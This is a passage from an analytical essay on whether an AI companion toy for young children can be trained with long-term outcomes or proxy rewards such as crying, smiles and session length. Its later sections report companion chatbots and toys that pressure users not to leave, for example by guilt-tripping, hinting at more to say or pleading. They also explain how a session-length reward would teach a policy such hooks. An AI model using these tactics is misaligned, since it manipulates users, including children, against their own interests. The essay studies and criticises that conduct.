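Researchers have already run such trials with AI tutors for older children, and two reports from 2026 give a good idea of what the trials can achieve.

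Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature that makes the Gemini chatbot act as a tutor. The researchers randomly assigned half the maths classrooms in each school and grade to use it. Teachers in those classrooms planned the lessons, had students work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so a difference in training could not explain the result. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

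*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes the trial in Tennessee, which took place in daily remedial maths sessions. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each of 18 middle schools. Students in those grades practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions.

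| | Gemini in Sierra Leone | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, aged 13 or older | students below grade level in grades 6–8 |
| Randomly assigned groups | 48 classrooms in 12 schools | 53 grades in 18 schools |
| Comparison | usual lessons without Gemini | usual remedial sessions, often with other maths software |
| Period | eight weeks | two school years |
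| Average effect on maths scores | 0.26 SD | 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year |

These results are much better evidence than usage logs, though neither study gives a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, or from almost nothing to a very large gain. In Tennessee, the estimated effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two-year average of 0.06 SD is also close to what chance could produce, although the estimate for a single term is somewhat firmer.

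Both trials tested maths over weeks or months, and neither establishes a lasting change in development. Oreopoulos and Low tested whether gains from the first year lasted into the second, but their estimate was too imprecise to tell. The students were also much older than the children who would use the bear.

Researchers can lose the benefit of random assignment if they later select which children to compare. In Tennessee, students left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough. If the programme worked, some students would leave because of it, and a comparison of those who remained would omit the students it had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept students in the analysis after they left the sessions. When they compared only the remaining students, those in the programme had started the term 0.09 SD behind those in the control group, about twice the gap in the full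 sample. The estimated effect hardly changed in this case, but the researchers could no longer rely on random assignment to make the groups alike.

### One average for thousands of replies

Each trial estimates the average effect of a whole programme in one setting over one period. Students in Sierra Leone exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini in 7,421 conversations, but the trial's main result is a single number, 0.258 SD. This is the combined effect of Gemini's replies, the devices, the work in pairs and the teachers' lesson plans. Google stresses that the teachers' part was essential. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial, so the result can't be attributed to one model.

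Researchers can break down the average effect by groups of students if they recorded the groups beforehand. In Sierra Leone, the effect was about 0.2 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting maths score. This suggests that a policy that is good on average may do little for children who start behind. The breakdown doesn't show which replies helped the stronger students.

The Tennessee trial shows why dividing the average effect into smaller pieces doesn't work. Oreopoulos and Low calculate that the effect is equivalent to about 0.04 SD for each weekly chat with Khanmigo, or 0.025 to 0.028 SD for each additional skill that students mastered per week. Both figures restate the same measured effect, the first by attributing all of it to chats and the second by attributing all of it to mastered skills. The trial can't establish which attribution is right, because assignment to the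 programme increased chats, practice time and mastered skills together.

The researchers doubt that the chats did much. The typical student sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and the gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Within the programme group, students who chatted more did slightly better, but that link disappeared when the researchers controlled for the skills students had mastered. Students also chose how much to chat, so confounding could have produced the original link. A reward of 0.04 SD per chat would have trained Khanmigo to start more chats, even though there is little reason to think the chats helped students learn maths.

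The two averages also don't show which tutor is better. The effect in Sierra Leone was several times larger, but teachers there built lessons around Gemini, while students in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo. Many control students in Tennessee also had other practice software. Swapping the two tutors might have changed the results a lot or hardly at all. To compare the tutors, researchers would have to assign both at random in the same schools over the same period, and repeat the trial for every new version.

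Google plans to link particular tutoring moves to learning outcomes in future trials. If the researchers only look for moves that went with higher scores, confounding will return, because tutors reply differently to struggling students than to confident ones. Assigning the moves at random would avoid this, but each trial would then have to detect the effect of a much smaller change than adding or removing a tutor.

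## Crediting one exchange among thousands

A randomised trial can show that a bear helps children, but training also requires knowing which replies to make more likely. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 about dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. The survey adds that late, noisy feedback makes it hard to tell good decisions from luck.

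### Spreading one score over every reply

The simplest method gives every action the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes a common algorithm, GRPO, that does this. The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt gets a final score. Training subtracts the group's average from that score, then makes every word of the attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training can therefore penalize dozens of correct steps as much as the one wrong step that came before them.

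This method strengthens or weakens every reply in a child's log according to the child's later score, which also depends on the other replies and on events unrelated to the bear. If a child who used the bear scores 0.4 SD above average at age six, the method strengthens all 21,900 replies in her log, including any that brushed off her sadness. If another child misses months of preschool through illness and scores 0.4 SD below average, it weakens all of the bear's replies to him, including the best ones.

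With enough children these errors average out, because a reply that really helps will appear slightly more often in the logs of children who do well. But Zhang estimates that in a task of 100 turns with a pass-or-fail score, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a task of one turn. The bear has more than 20,000 turns. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained this way ended up repeating themselves, because the signal was too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

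Discounting reduces the noise by giving most of the credit to recent actions. With a factor of 0.99 per exchange, the weight of the age-six score at the first exchange is 0.99 to the power of 21,900, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶. The last 100 exchanges, about five days of talk, would get 63% of the credit. The last month would get more than 99%, so the bear would be trained almost entirely on what it said in the month before the test.

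A discount factor of 0.99995 would leave the first exchange with about a third of the full weight, but most of the noise would return. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains that discounting makes the estimates much less noisy but biases them if actions have lasting effects. The manufacturer wants to reward lasting effects, so discounting would bias its estimates.

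### How many children each comparison needs

Suppose the bear's only effect is to raise language scores at age six by 0.1 SD, and that this comes entirely from asking questions instead of making comments. If all 21,900 exchanges contribute equally, one question adds 0.1 / 21,900, or about 0.0000046 SD.

*Power calculations*, from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, gives the standard formula for the size of a trial. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96, which sum to the multiplier of 2.8 that Jakiela uses in *Power Calculations*. With two equal groups and the effect measured in standard deviations, a trial needs 2.8² × 4 / effect² children in total, or about 31.4 / effect².

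A trial can compare whole policies by giving half the children a bear that always asks questions and the other half one that never does. If the effect is 0.1 SD, the trial needs 31.4 / 0.1² = 3,140 children.

In this trial, each bear chooses between a question and a comment at random, with equal odds, for every reply. The analyst then checks whether children who happened to hear more questions score higher. But the children all hear nearly the same number of questions. The average is 10,950, and the SD is only √21,900 / 2 = 74. If each question adds 0.0000046 SD to a child's language score, a child one SD above the average gains only about 0.0003 SD from the 74 extra questions. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of children times the variance in how many questions they heard, which is 21,900 / 4 = 5,475. The trial therefore needs 2.8² / (5,475 × 0.0000046²), or about 69 million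 children, roughly half of all the babies born in the world in a year.

In a trial of a single exchange, half the children hear a question when the tower falls, half hear a comment, and everything else stays the same. The effect is 0.0000046 SD, so the trial needs 31.4 / 0.0000046², or about 1.5 trillion children, which is around 180 times the number of people alive.

The table adds a compromise in which each bear switches at random between questions and comments once a month.

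| What the manufacturer randomises | What it can estimate | Children needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy, once per child | the effect of three years of questions | 3,140 |
| Questions or comments, every month | the average effect of a month of questions | 113,000 |
| A question or a comment, at every exchange | the average effect of one question | 69 million |
| The reply at one chosen exchange | the effect of that question | 1.5 trillion |

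In the first three rows, the number of children is 3,140 times the number of random choices made for each child (1, 36 or 21,900). More choices make the children's experiences more alike, so there is less difference to learn from. Salimans and colleagues found the same pattern in theory. The noise in a training method's estimates grows almost in proportion to the number of steps if the method varies each action separately, but doesn't depend on the number of steps if it varies the policy as a whole.

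### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the manufacturer tests every child at six and that every child uses the bear they were given. If a fifth of the children drop out, the whole-policy trial would have to start with about 3,900. J-PAL calculates that if only half the treatment group takes up a programme, a trial needs four times as many people, or about 12,600 here. Assigning bears to whole preschools would also raise the number, because children at the same preschool tend to resemble one another. With 50 children per preschool and a typical degree of resemblance, the trial would need about 13,900.

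Other corrections would help, but not by much compared with a gap of 21,900 times. For example, if a test at age three predicted half the variation in scores at six, adjusting for it would halve every figure in the table.

The assumption that effects add up is more important. Perhaps only 1% of exchanges make any difference. Each of those 219 exchanges would then have 100 times the effect, and testing one of them would take about 150 million children. The manufacturer could estimate their average effect with about 690,000 children if it knew in advance which exchanges mattered and randomised only those. Without knowing that, it would still need 69 million to estimate the effect by randomising every exchange.

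Replies may also change one another's effects. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, gives examples from phone apps that prompt people to change their habits. Prompts that come close together can tire people, so each one has less effect. An early prompt can also work indirectly, by changing the person's later circumstances. A tenth question in a row from the bear might just annoy the child. Or questions might help only if the bear asks them reliably, in which case asking them at random half the time might have no effect. A trial of whole policies could still detect the benefit of asking reliably, but a trial that randomised every exchange would miss it however many children took part.

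A few exchanges could have large effects on their own, for instance if the bear encouraged a child to do something dangerous. Developers can judge such replies directly, without waiting for a test at age six.

### What a trial of whole policies can decide

Single exchanges can't be credited with developmental outcomes, but broad policies can, slowly. A trial with 3,140 children is feasible: the main sample in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten study had 2,990. A manufacturer could compare four versions of the bear with 1,570 children each, 6,280 in all, and have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between any two. (Correcting for the number of comparisons would raise this somewhat.)

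A trial could also be used only to check whether a version does harm. A one-sided test can detect a loss of 0.1 SD with about 2,500 children, and the manufacturer or a regulator could then withdraw that version, even without knowing which replies caused the harm. This seems to me the most realistic use of long-term outcomes, though any harm to the children in the trial would already have happened.

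Choosing between two good versions is harder, because they will probably differ by less. Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD takes 78,500 children.

Even a successful trial provides very little information compared with what training uses. In three years it yields one comparison between two versions, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning scored replies to about 31,000 prompts.

Salimans and colleagues' method, evolution strategies, makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, scores each copy as a whole by its final result, and shifts the policy towards the changes that scored well. It tolerates long delays, and with 1,440 processors it trained a simulated human figure to walk in under ten minutes. But it generally used more data than methods that credit individual actions, up to ten times as much. In the worst case, the number of training steps also grows with the number of adjustable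 values in the policy, although Salimans and colleagues argue that the task's real difficulty matters more. For the bear, every altered copy would need its own group of children for three years.

### Why a long video game is easier

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team battle game Dota 2 and beat the world champions. A 45-minute game involves about 20,000 steps, almost as many as one of the bear's episodes, so the number of steps can't be the whole problem.

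The main difference is that computers can play many games at once. At the peak of training, each batch of data held about 2.9 million steps, equivalent to nearly 150 full games, and the system processed a batch roughly every two seconds. A comparable batch for the bear would take three years with each of almost 150 children. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to carry over to other two-team contests that can be simulated hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, but a child's time with the bear is very different from such a contest.

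OpenAI Five's designers also rewarded it for things like collecting resources and penalized it when a character died, rather than relying only on the final result. They considered these extra signals important for success. The signals were proxies, but the designers could soon tell from wins and losses whether they were misdirecting the system. Discounting also favored fairly near-term rewards. The longest horizons the researchers tried were 6 to 12 minutes, or about 2,700 to 5,400 steps.

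The data also had to be fresh. Early in the project, the system trained only on completed games, so some of the data was several hours old when the system used it. The resulting updates were often useless or destructive. Reusing the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The bear's data would be up to three years old, and with so few children, the manufacturer would be under pressure to reuse it many times.

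### Randomising every reply and measuring sooner

Researchers who develop health apps can test individual prompts. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposes trials that randomise each person again at every decision point, often hundreds or thousands of times. Its example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly either suggests some activity or sends nothing, unless the person is driving or already walking. A wristband then counts the person's steps over the next hour.

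Measuring an outcome after each decision lets one person provide up to 210 comparisons. Repeated randomising then makes the trial much more efficient, whereas with a single score at the end it made the children more alike. If a question from the bear made the child's next turn 0.1 SD longer, the manufacturer would need about 3,140 exchanges to detect the effect, treating the exchanges as independent. Sixteen children could provide that many in ten days.

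The drawback is that the trial measures a short-term outcome. Liao and colleagues choose the number of participants needed to detect an effect over the next hour, and *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) still plans trials around short-term outcomes. Qian notes that researchers usually rely on theories of behaviour to assume that long-term effects exist. A child's longer next turn might lead to better language at age six, or the child might just be answering a longer question.

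Qian developed a method for estimating the late effect from the same kind of trial and applied it to HeartSteps. The late outcome was average daily steps in the sixth week, with data from 37 people. Sending one suggestion rather than none at a given decision point raised that average by an estimated 69 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245. If the effects added up over the 175 decision points in the first five weeks, they would total about 12,000 extra steps a day. That is hard to believe, so the estimate is probably mostly noise.

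Qian also estimated that the first suggestion added 344 steps a day and that later ones added less, and suggested that early prompts may help form a habit. The interval for the first suggestion runs from −74 to 761 steps, so this idea still needs testing. The delay here was only a few weeks.

### Redistributing a late score

Another approach keeps the late score but tries to divide it better among the steps that came before. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict an episode's final score from everything that happened in it. Each step then gets credit equal to the change in the prediction at that step. If the predicted score for a child at age six rises from 0.100 to 0.101 SD after the reply about the tower, that exchange gets 0.001 SD of credit.

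Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward this way doesn't change which policy is best, because each episode's total stays the same. In their experiments, RUDDER sped up learning on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and improved scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

The proof would protect the manufacturer only if the credits added up to the child's actual score, which doesn't exist until the child is six. If the manufacturer trained on the forecasts before then, it would be rewarding a proxy.

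The network also learns from completed episodes, so the manufacturer would need a first group of children who had already reached six. The network would then have to detect effects of 0.0000046 SD in their logs, with the same noise as before. It could do better only by relying on stronger patterns, such as children who speak in longer sentences at four having better language at six. Sentence length would then be an intermediate marker, and the bear would get credit for whatever seemed to lengthen sentences.

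A network that forecasts the final score well can still assign credit to the wrong moment. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that later events can "explain away" the actions that caused a reward. If a child's vocabulary at five predicts the final score, the network may assign the credit to the conversation in which the new words appeared, and little to the months of talk in which the child learned them.

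Learning a value function leads to much the same result. A value function estimates the expected final score from the current situation, and an action earns credit if it leads to a better expected score than the average action there. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that this turns a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. For the bear, the present consists of what it has heard: the child's words, how readily the child answers, and how often the child cries. A value function built on these markers would forecast the child's later development only as well as the markers predict it.

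Later methods have not removed this need. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021) uses a network to split a delayed reward into immediate ones. On a pole-balancing task, an agent trained on those rewards did as well as one given the true immediate rewards, but the true reward was 1 for every step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several other successors to RUDDER, one of which divides the reward equally among all steps.

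The problem remains open for language models too. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) says a central challenge is turning final outcomes into reliable credit for earlier actions, particularly those far from the end. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with comparisons between individual steps, without using a separate network to predict the outcome. This improves results on simulated household tasks and online shopping, though these simulations can be rerun as often as training requires.

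According to Zhang, assigning exact credit to an action would require researchers to restore the situation just before it, try an alternative and let both versions run to the end. In mathematics, the VinePPO method comes close by having the model finish the same partial solution several times, but nobody can rerun a child's development from an earlier point. Zhang classes predictions and judges' scores as proxies unless researchers have checked them against such reruns.

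*MICA* (2026) applies credit assignment to emotional-support conversations, which are closer to what the bear does. A judge scores each reply by how much it shifts the user's state. In one sample conversation, a user is thrilled to have finally learned to parallel park, and the judge gives the model's congratulations a point on each of three scales. That score is available soon enough to train on, but it measures only the reply's immediate effect.

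## Crying, smiles and session length as rewards

A toy's sensors can supply a reward as quickly as a judge's score. A microphone picks up crying, a camera picks up smiles, and a clock records how long the child stays. These signals avoid the three-year wait and the impossible sample sizes, but each can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the child's development.

### Crying that stops

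Cry detectors typically cut a recording into short pieces, measure features such as pitch and loudness, and pass them to a classifier that estimates whether each piece contains crying. A designer could turn this into a reward by counting the seconds of crying in the minute before the bear replies and subtracting the seconds in the minute after. If a child cries for 50 seconds of the first minute and 10 seconds of the second, the reward is 40.

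The detectors make many mistakes. For *Infant Crying Detection in Real-World Environments*, Yao, Micheletti and colleagues (2022) labelled more than 780 hours of audio from recorders that babies wore at home. Their model caught about 55% of the crying, and about a third of the sounds it flagged as crying were something else. These errors add noise to the reward, and a policy could also benefit from them. If the bear plays loud music over a sobbing child, the detector may register less crying, so the policy earns a reward without calming the child.

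Some cots already respond to crying. The SNOO, a motorised bassinet from Happiest Baby, rocks the baby and plays white noise, and it increases both when it detects crying. If the baby doesn't settle within a few minutes, the cot stops rocking and alerts the parents. A fixed series of steps could produce this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that anyone trained the cot with a reward.

Suppose a designer replaced the fixed steps with a policy rewarded for quiet. A baby wakes hungry. Rocking quiets her in 40 seconds, while calling a parent means two more minutes of crying before she gets milk. The reward favours rocking, although she needed a feed. Measuring for longer would catch some of these mistakes, because a hungry baby will soon cry again. But a baby may also go quiet because something distracted her or because she gave up on anyone coming, and the microphone records the same silence as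 when somebody comforted her.

Changing the subject may be the quickest way to stop a three-year-old's tears. If the bear asks what happened, the child may cry harder while explaining it, whereas she may stop at once if it starts a song. A reward for less crying would therefore favor the song, even though the conversation might teach her more about coping with sadness. The studies of parents who calm children with phones and tablets raise the same worry, though they can't establish that the devices caused the later problems.

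A small study suggests that babies may still be stressed after they stop crying. In *Asynchrony of Mother–Infant Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Activity*, Middlemiss, Granger and colleagues (2012) followed 25 babies aged 4 to 10 months through a residential sleep programme in New Zealand, where the babies learned to fall asleep without a response to their crying. By the third night the babies had stopped crying at bedtime and their mothers' levels of the stress hormone cortisol had fallen, but the babies' own cortisol had not. The study had no control group and no measurements from the babies' homes, so the unfamiliar building could explain the babies' raised levels. The study also doesn't show that the programme harmed anybody.

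Longer studies have looked for such harm and have not found it. *Five-Year Follow-up of Harms and Benefits of Behavioral Infant Sleep Intervention* (Price, Wake and colleagues, 2012) reports on an Australian randomised trial of 326 children whose parents had described a sleep problem at seven months. Nurses taught parents in one group to settle their babies by "controlled comforting", in which parents return to a crying baby at increasing intervals, or "camping out", in which a parent sits beside the cot and gradually moves further away over several nights. The other group received the usual care.

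The programme worked in the short term. At 12 months, 39% of mothers in the programme group still reported a sleep problem, compared with 55% in the control group. When Price and colleagues assessed 225 of the children at age six, they found no evidence of a difference between the groups in emotional or behavioural problems, sleep, stress, closeness to parents or the mothers' mental health.

This null result doesn't rule out small effects. A trial with 225 children has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 SD, by the formula from the previous section (the square root of 31.4 / 225). The chance was slightly lower here because the researchers randomised whole clinics. A loss of 0.1 SD could easily have gone unnoticed. Nearly a third of the families had also dropped out. Price and colleagues conclude only that the techniques have no "marked" lasting effects, good or bad. *Behavioral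 Interventions for Infant Sleep Problems* (Gradisar, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), a smaller randomised trial with 43 babies, found no difference in attachment or behaviour a year later between babies whose parents had delayed their responses to crying and those whose parents had not.

So it would be wrong to assume that a system that gets babies to settle without comfort harms them. But although the Australian programme improved what a sleep monitor might have measured, six-year-olds whose parents had followed it were no better off than the others. If that holds more widely, a designer could learn very little about harm or benefit to development from a reward for quiet nights. The trials also studied parents, who know their baby and can decide that a particular cry needs a feed or a doctor, and nobody has followed up children whose crying a machine managed.

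There is still a good argument for rewarding relief. A crying child is usually unhappy, and making her less unhappy is worthwhile even if it has no effect on her at age six, just as it is worth treating pain that will do no lasting harm. Exhausted parents matter too. A manufacturer could reasonably aim to reduce distress, as long as it didn't claim that this helps children learn to calm themselves. It would also need to keep the SNOO's last step, the call to a parent, as a rule that training can't remove, because a reward for immediate quiet does little to reinforce that call.

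### Smiles and engaged faces

Researchers have tried rewarding a machine for children's facial expressions. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes an early trial with Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear. Children aged three to five played a tablet game about a trip to Spain in their preschool classrooms, with Tega as a teammate. A cartoon toucan on the tablet taught them Spanish words.

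Whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time, the robot chose an emotional response. It could act excited and say "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", for example, or yawn and say it was tired, or do nothing. It had seven options in all. A phone beside it ran Affdex, commercial software that analyses faces. Affdex estimated the child's valence, or how positive the expression looked, from −100 to 100, and the child's engagement from 0 to 100. The reward combined the two:

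reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

Rescaling valence puts both parts on a scale from 0 to 100. A child with a neutral face (valence 0) and engagement of 30 gives a reward of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38. If she laughs, and valence rises to 60 and engagement to 70, the reward is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74.

The policy was a table of 168 entries, one for each response in each of 24 situations. The situation depended on the child's valence and engagement, whether she had touched the tablet in the last five seconds, and whether her last answer was right. The robot could therefore respond differently to right and wrong answers, but correctness was not part of the reward. The robot received the same reward when a child laughed after a wrong answer as when she laughed after a right one.

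Thirty-four children took part over two months, in up to seven sessions of several minutes each. Gordon and colleagues analysed the 27 who completed at least three sessions, then excluded nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Of the remaining 18, nine had a robot that learned from the reward and nine had one that kept its starting policy.

Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 points with the fixed one. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.025), although the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. Each group had nine children, so a few unusual children could have had a large influence on the result.

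Even if the effect is real, the learning algorithm may not have caused it. The starting policy mostly mirrored the child's mood, with a lean towards negative responses when the child was wrong or distracted. The fixed robot kept this policy for two months. The learning robot chose its responses at random three quarters of the time in the first session, half in the second and a quarter after that, so its behaviour was also more varied. Children may have tired of a predictable and rather negative robot. A third group with a robot that always chose at random would have helped to separate these explanations.

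Engagement had the larger weight in the reward, but it hardly changed in response to the robot's gestures. Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each gesture and found a significant change in engagement only after the yawn, when engagement fell and valence rose. A point of valence adds 0.2 to the reward and a point of engagement adds 0.6, so a yawn increases the reward only if valence rises more than three times as much as engagement falls. Whether training encourages yawning therefore depends on the weights, which the designers set without any evidence about which combination helps children learn Spanish.

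The children learned some Spanish, especially the most frequent words, such as "blue" and "monkey". Gordon and colleagues aimed to maximise long-term learning by managing children's emotions, but they report no comparison of learning between the two groups, so their evidence covers only the emotions.

A later robot from the same laboratory, Tega, was rewarded equally for learning and engagement. In Park, Grover and colleagues' *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (2019), Tega told stories from picture books to children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. It asked questions along the way, and then each child retold the story. The policy chose how difficult the next story should be.

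The engagement half combined whether the child answered the robot's question with how animated her face was compared with her usual range, whether or not she was smiling. The score was between 25 and 100 if she answered and between −100 and −25 if she didn't, so a child who answered with a blank face scored higher than an excited child who didn't answer. The learning half was based on the retelling. It was 100 if the child reused a phrase with a new word and grammar at or above her own level, lower for easier phrases, and −100 if she reused nothing.

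The study compared 67 children in three groups over three months. At the end, the children took a test of 25 words from the stories. For each word they chose one of four pictures, so a child who guessed every time would get about 75% wrong.

| Group | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that learned from the reward | 74% | 51% |
| Robot with a fixed series of stories | 75% | 61% |
| No robot | 79% | 75% |

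The children with the learning robot got about two and a half more of the 25 words right than those with the fixed one, a difference of 0.69 SD. This is promising for a reward based partly on faces, but it doesn't show that the faces helped, because no group had a robot rewarded for engagement alone or for learning alone. The test also covered words the robot had recently taught, and the evidence on fadeout gives little reason to expect the whole gap to last.

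Park and colleagues give a sensible reason for including engagement. A reward for new words and grammar alone might push the robot to always choose the hardest book, and a bored or confused four-year-old won't learn much from that. Rewarding engagement as well limited this effect. For that purpose, engagement only has to show when a story is boring or confusing the child, which is much less demanding than serving as a measure of her development.

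Whether a happy or animated face goes with learning seems to depend on the situation. *Impact of Interaction Context on the Student Affect-Learning Relationship in Child-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2020) examined this with 40 children aged five to seven, who played a word game with the robot Tega in two sessions a week apart. For 21 of them, the robot acted as a tutor that knew every word and explained it. For the other 19, it acted as a fellow learner that guessed correctly only 40% of the time and asked the child for help.

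Children learned more from the tutor, gaining 3.6 of the 11 words on average, compared with 1.9 with the learner. But they were more expressive with the learner. Of the 14 facial measures that differed between the groups, 13 were higher with the learner, including attention and engagement, and only fear was higher with the tutor. A manufacturer who chose between the two robots by how engaged children's faces looked could well have picked the one that taught them less.

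Within each group, though, children's faces gave some information about learning. With the learner robot, 64 combinations of an expression and a moment in the game correlated with how many words the children learned, compared with nine with the tutor robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that children's reactions matter more when the robot isn't coaching them and they have to work out the meanings themselves. This is probably the best evidence that designers should not ignore faces altogether.

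The link between children's expressions and their learning changed direction from moment to moment. With the learner robot, children who showed more joy when they found out the result of their own turn tended to learn more words. But on turns where the child had been right, more joy and smiling went with learning fewer. Children who showed more signs of contempt or disgust when the robot got its result tended to learn more, perhaps because they were judging its guess closely. A reward that always adds points for positive valence would be wrong in some of these moments. The correlations are modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 in size. Some are probably due to chance, because the researchers tested 450 combinations for each robot and reported no correction for the number of tests.

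The sensor also introduces error. Chen and colleagues note that researchers had evaluated face-reading tools like Affdex only on adults' faces. They also cite an experiment in which people smiled out of frustration during a task designed to annoy them. Common tools treat every smile as positive, so a policy rewarded for smiles could earn points by frustrating a child.

A later MIT project, *Development, Deployment and Evaluation of Personalized Learning Companion Robots* (Breazeal, Park and colleagues, 2021), kept both goals, using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement and learning together, with 16 robots in classrooms and 12 in homes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the value of an expression should also depend on what the child and the robot have just done. But to find out what each expression means in each situation, researchers would have to compare it with a measure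 of learning.

### Session length

Session length is the easiest of the three to measure, because the toy only has to record the times of the first and last turns, without a camera or classifier. To train on single replies, a designer could give each reply 1 point if the child says anything within the next 30 seconds and 0 if not. Over a whole conversation, those points add up to roughly the number of turns.

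A good story or an interesting question makes a session longer. But a policy can also lengthen the session by making it hard for the child to leave. The bear could stop a bedtime story just before the dragon wakes up, or look hurt when the child says goodnight. It could also become the only way she can fall asleep, which would add a long session every evening. All of these would earn the same reward per minute as the good story, while the child lost sleep or time with other people.

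Apps for young children already contain features of this kind. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) examined 133 apps used by 160 children aged three to five. About four in five apps had at least one feature that encouraged children to play for longer or to buy something, such as a character who urged them to carry on or a countdown that created false urgency. The researchers did not test how much longer each feature kept children playing.

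An earlier study, *Screen Time Tantrums* (2016), suggests that children give up a screen more readily when the game or programme has reached a natural stopping point. Hiniker, Suh and colleagues interviewed parents of toddlers and preschoolers and asked another group of families to keep diaries. A reward for session length discourages natural stopping points, because children are more likely to end a session there.

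The clearest experiments concern adults and companion chatbots. People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives it another chance to prolong the session. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps reply to these goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then classified the replies, 200 from each app.

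In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving (the paper's abstract gives 43%). The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the chatbot would suffer if left alone. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which makes a commercial motive for the other apps' behaviour plausible. But the apps differ in many ways, and the audit covered only their replies, not how their makers trained them.

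The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. They recruited American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six messages, chosen at random, and each person could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The analysis covered 1,161 people, about 190 for each message.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
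|---|---|---|
| Hints at one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

A policy trained on session length would learn this ranking, with the hook at the top and the ordinary goodbye at the bottom. The hook made people curious, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written at least once more, and each of those messages would have counted as engagement. In 75% of the conversations, the person repeated that they were leaving. Some told the companion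 it was being creepy, and many stayed polite, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured use over months might therefore find that it was losing customers because of these tactics. That would protect adults better than a three-year-old, who may not recognise the manipulation and can't cancel the subscription. The experiments included no children, so we can only guess how a child would respond to a pleading bear, but there is little reason to expect a child to find it easier to leave than an adult would.

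Some toys do respond to goodbyes in similar ways. The American consumer group PIRG tested four AI toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, and two of them at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). According to a campaign email reproduced on the website Political Emails, one of the two, a small robot called Miko 3, sometimes played a song when testers told it they had to go. Once it shook its head, showed sad eyes and suggested another activity.

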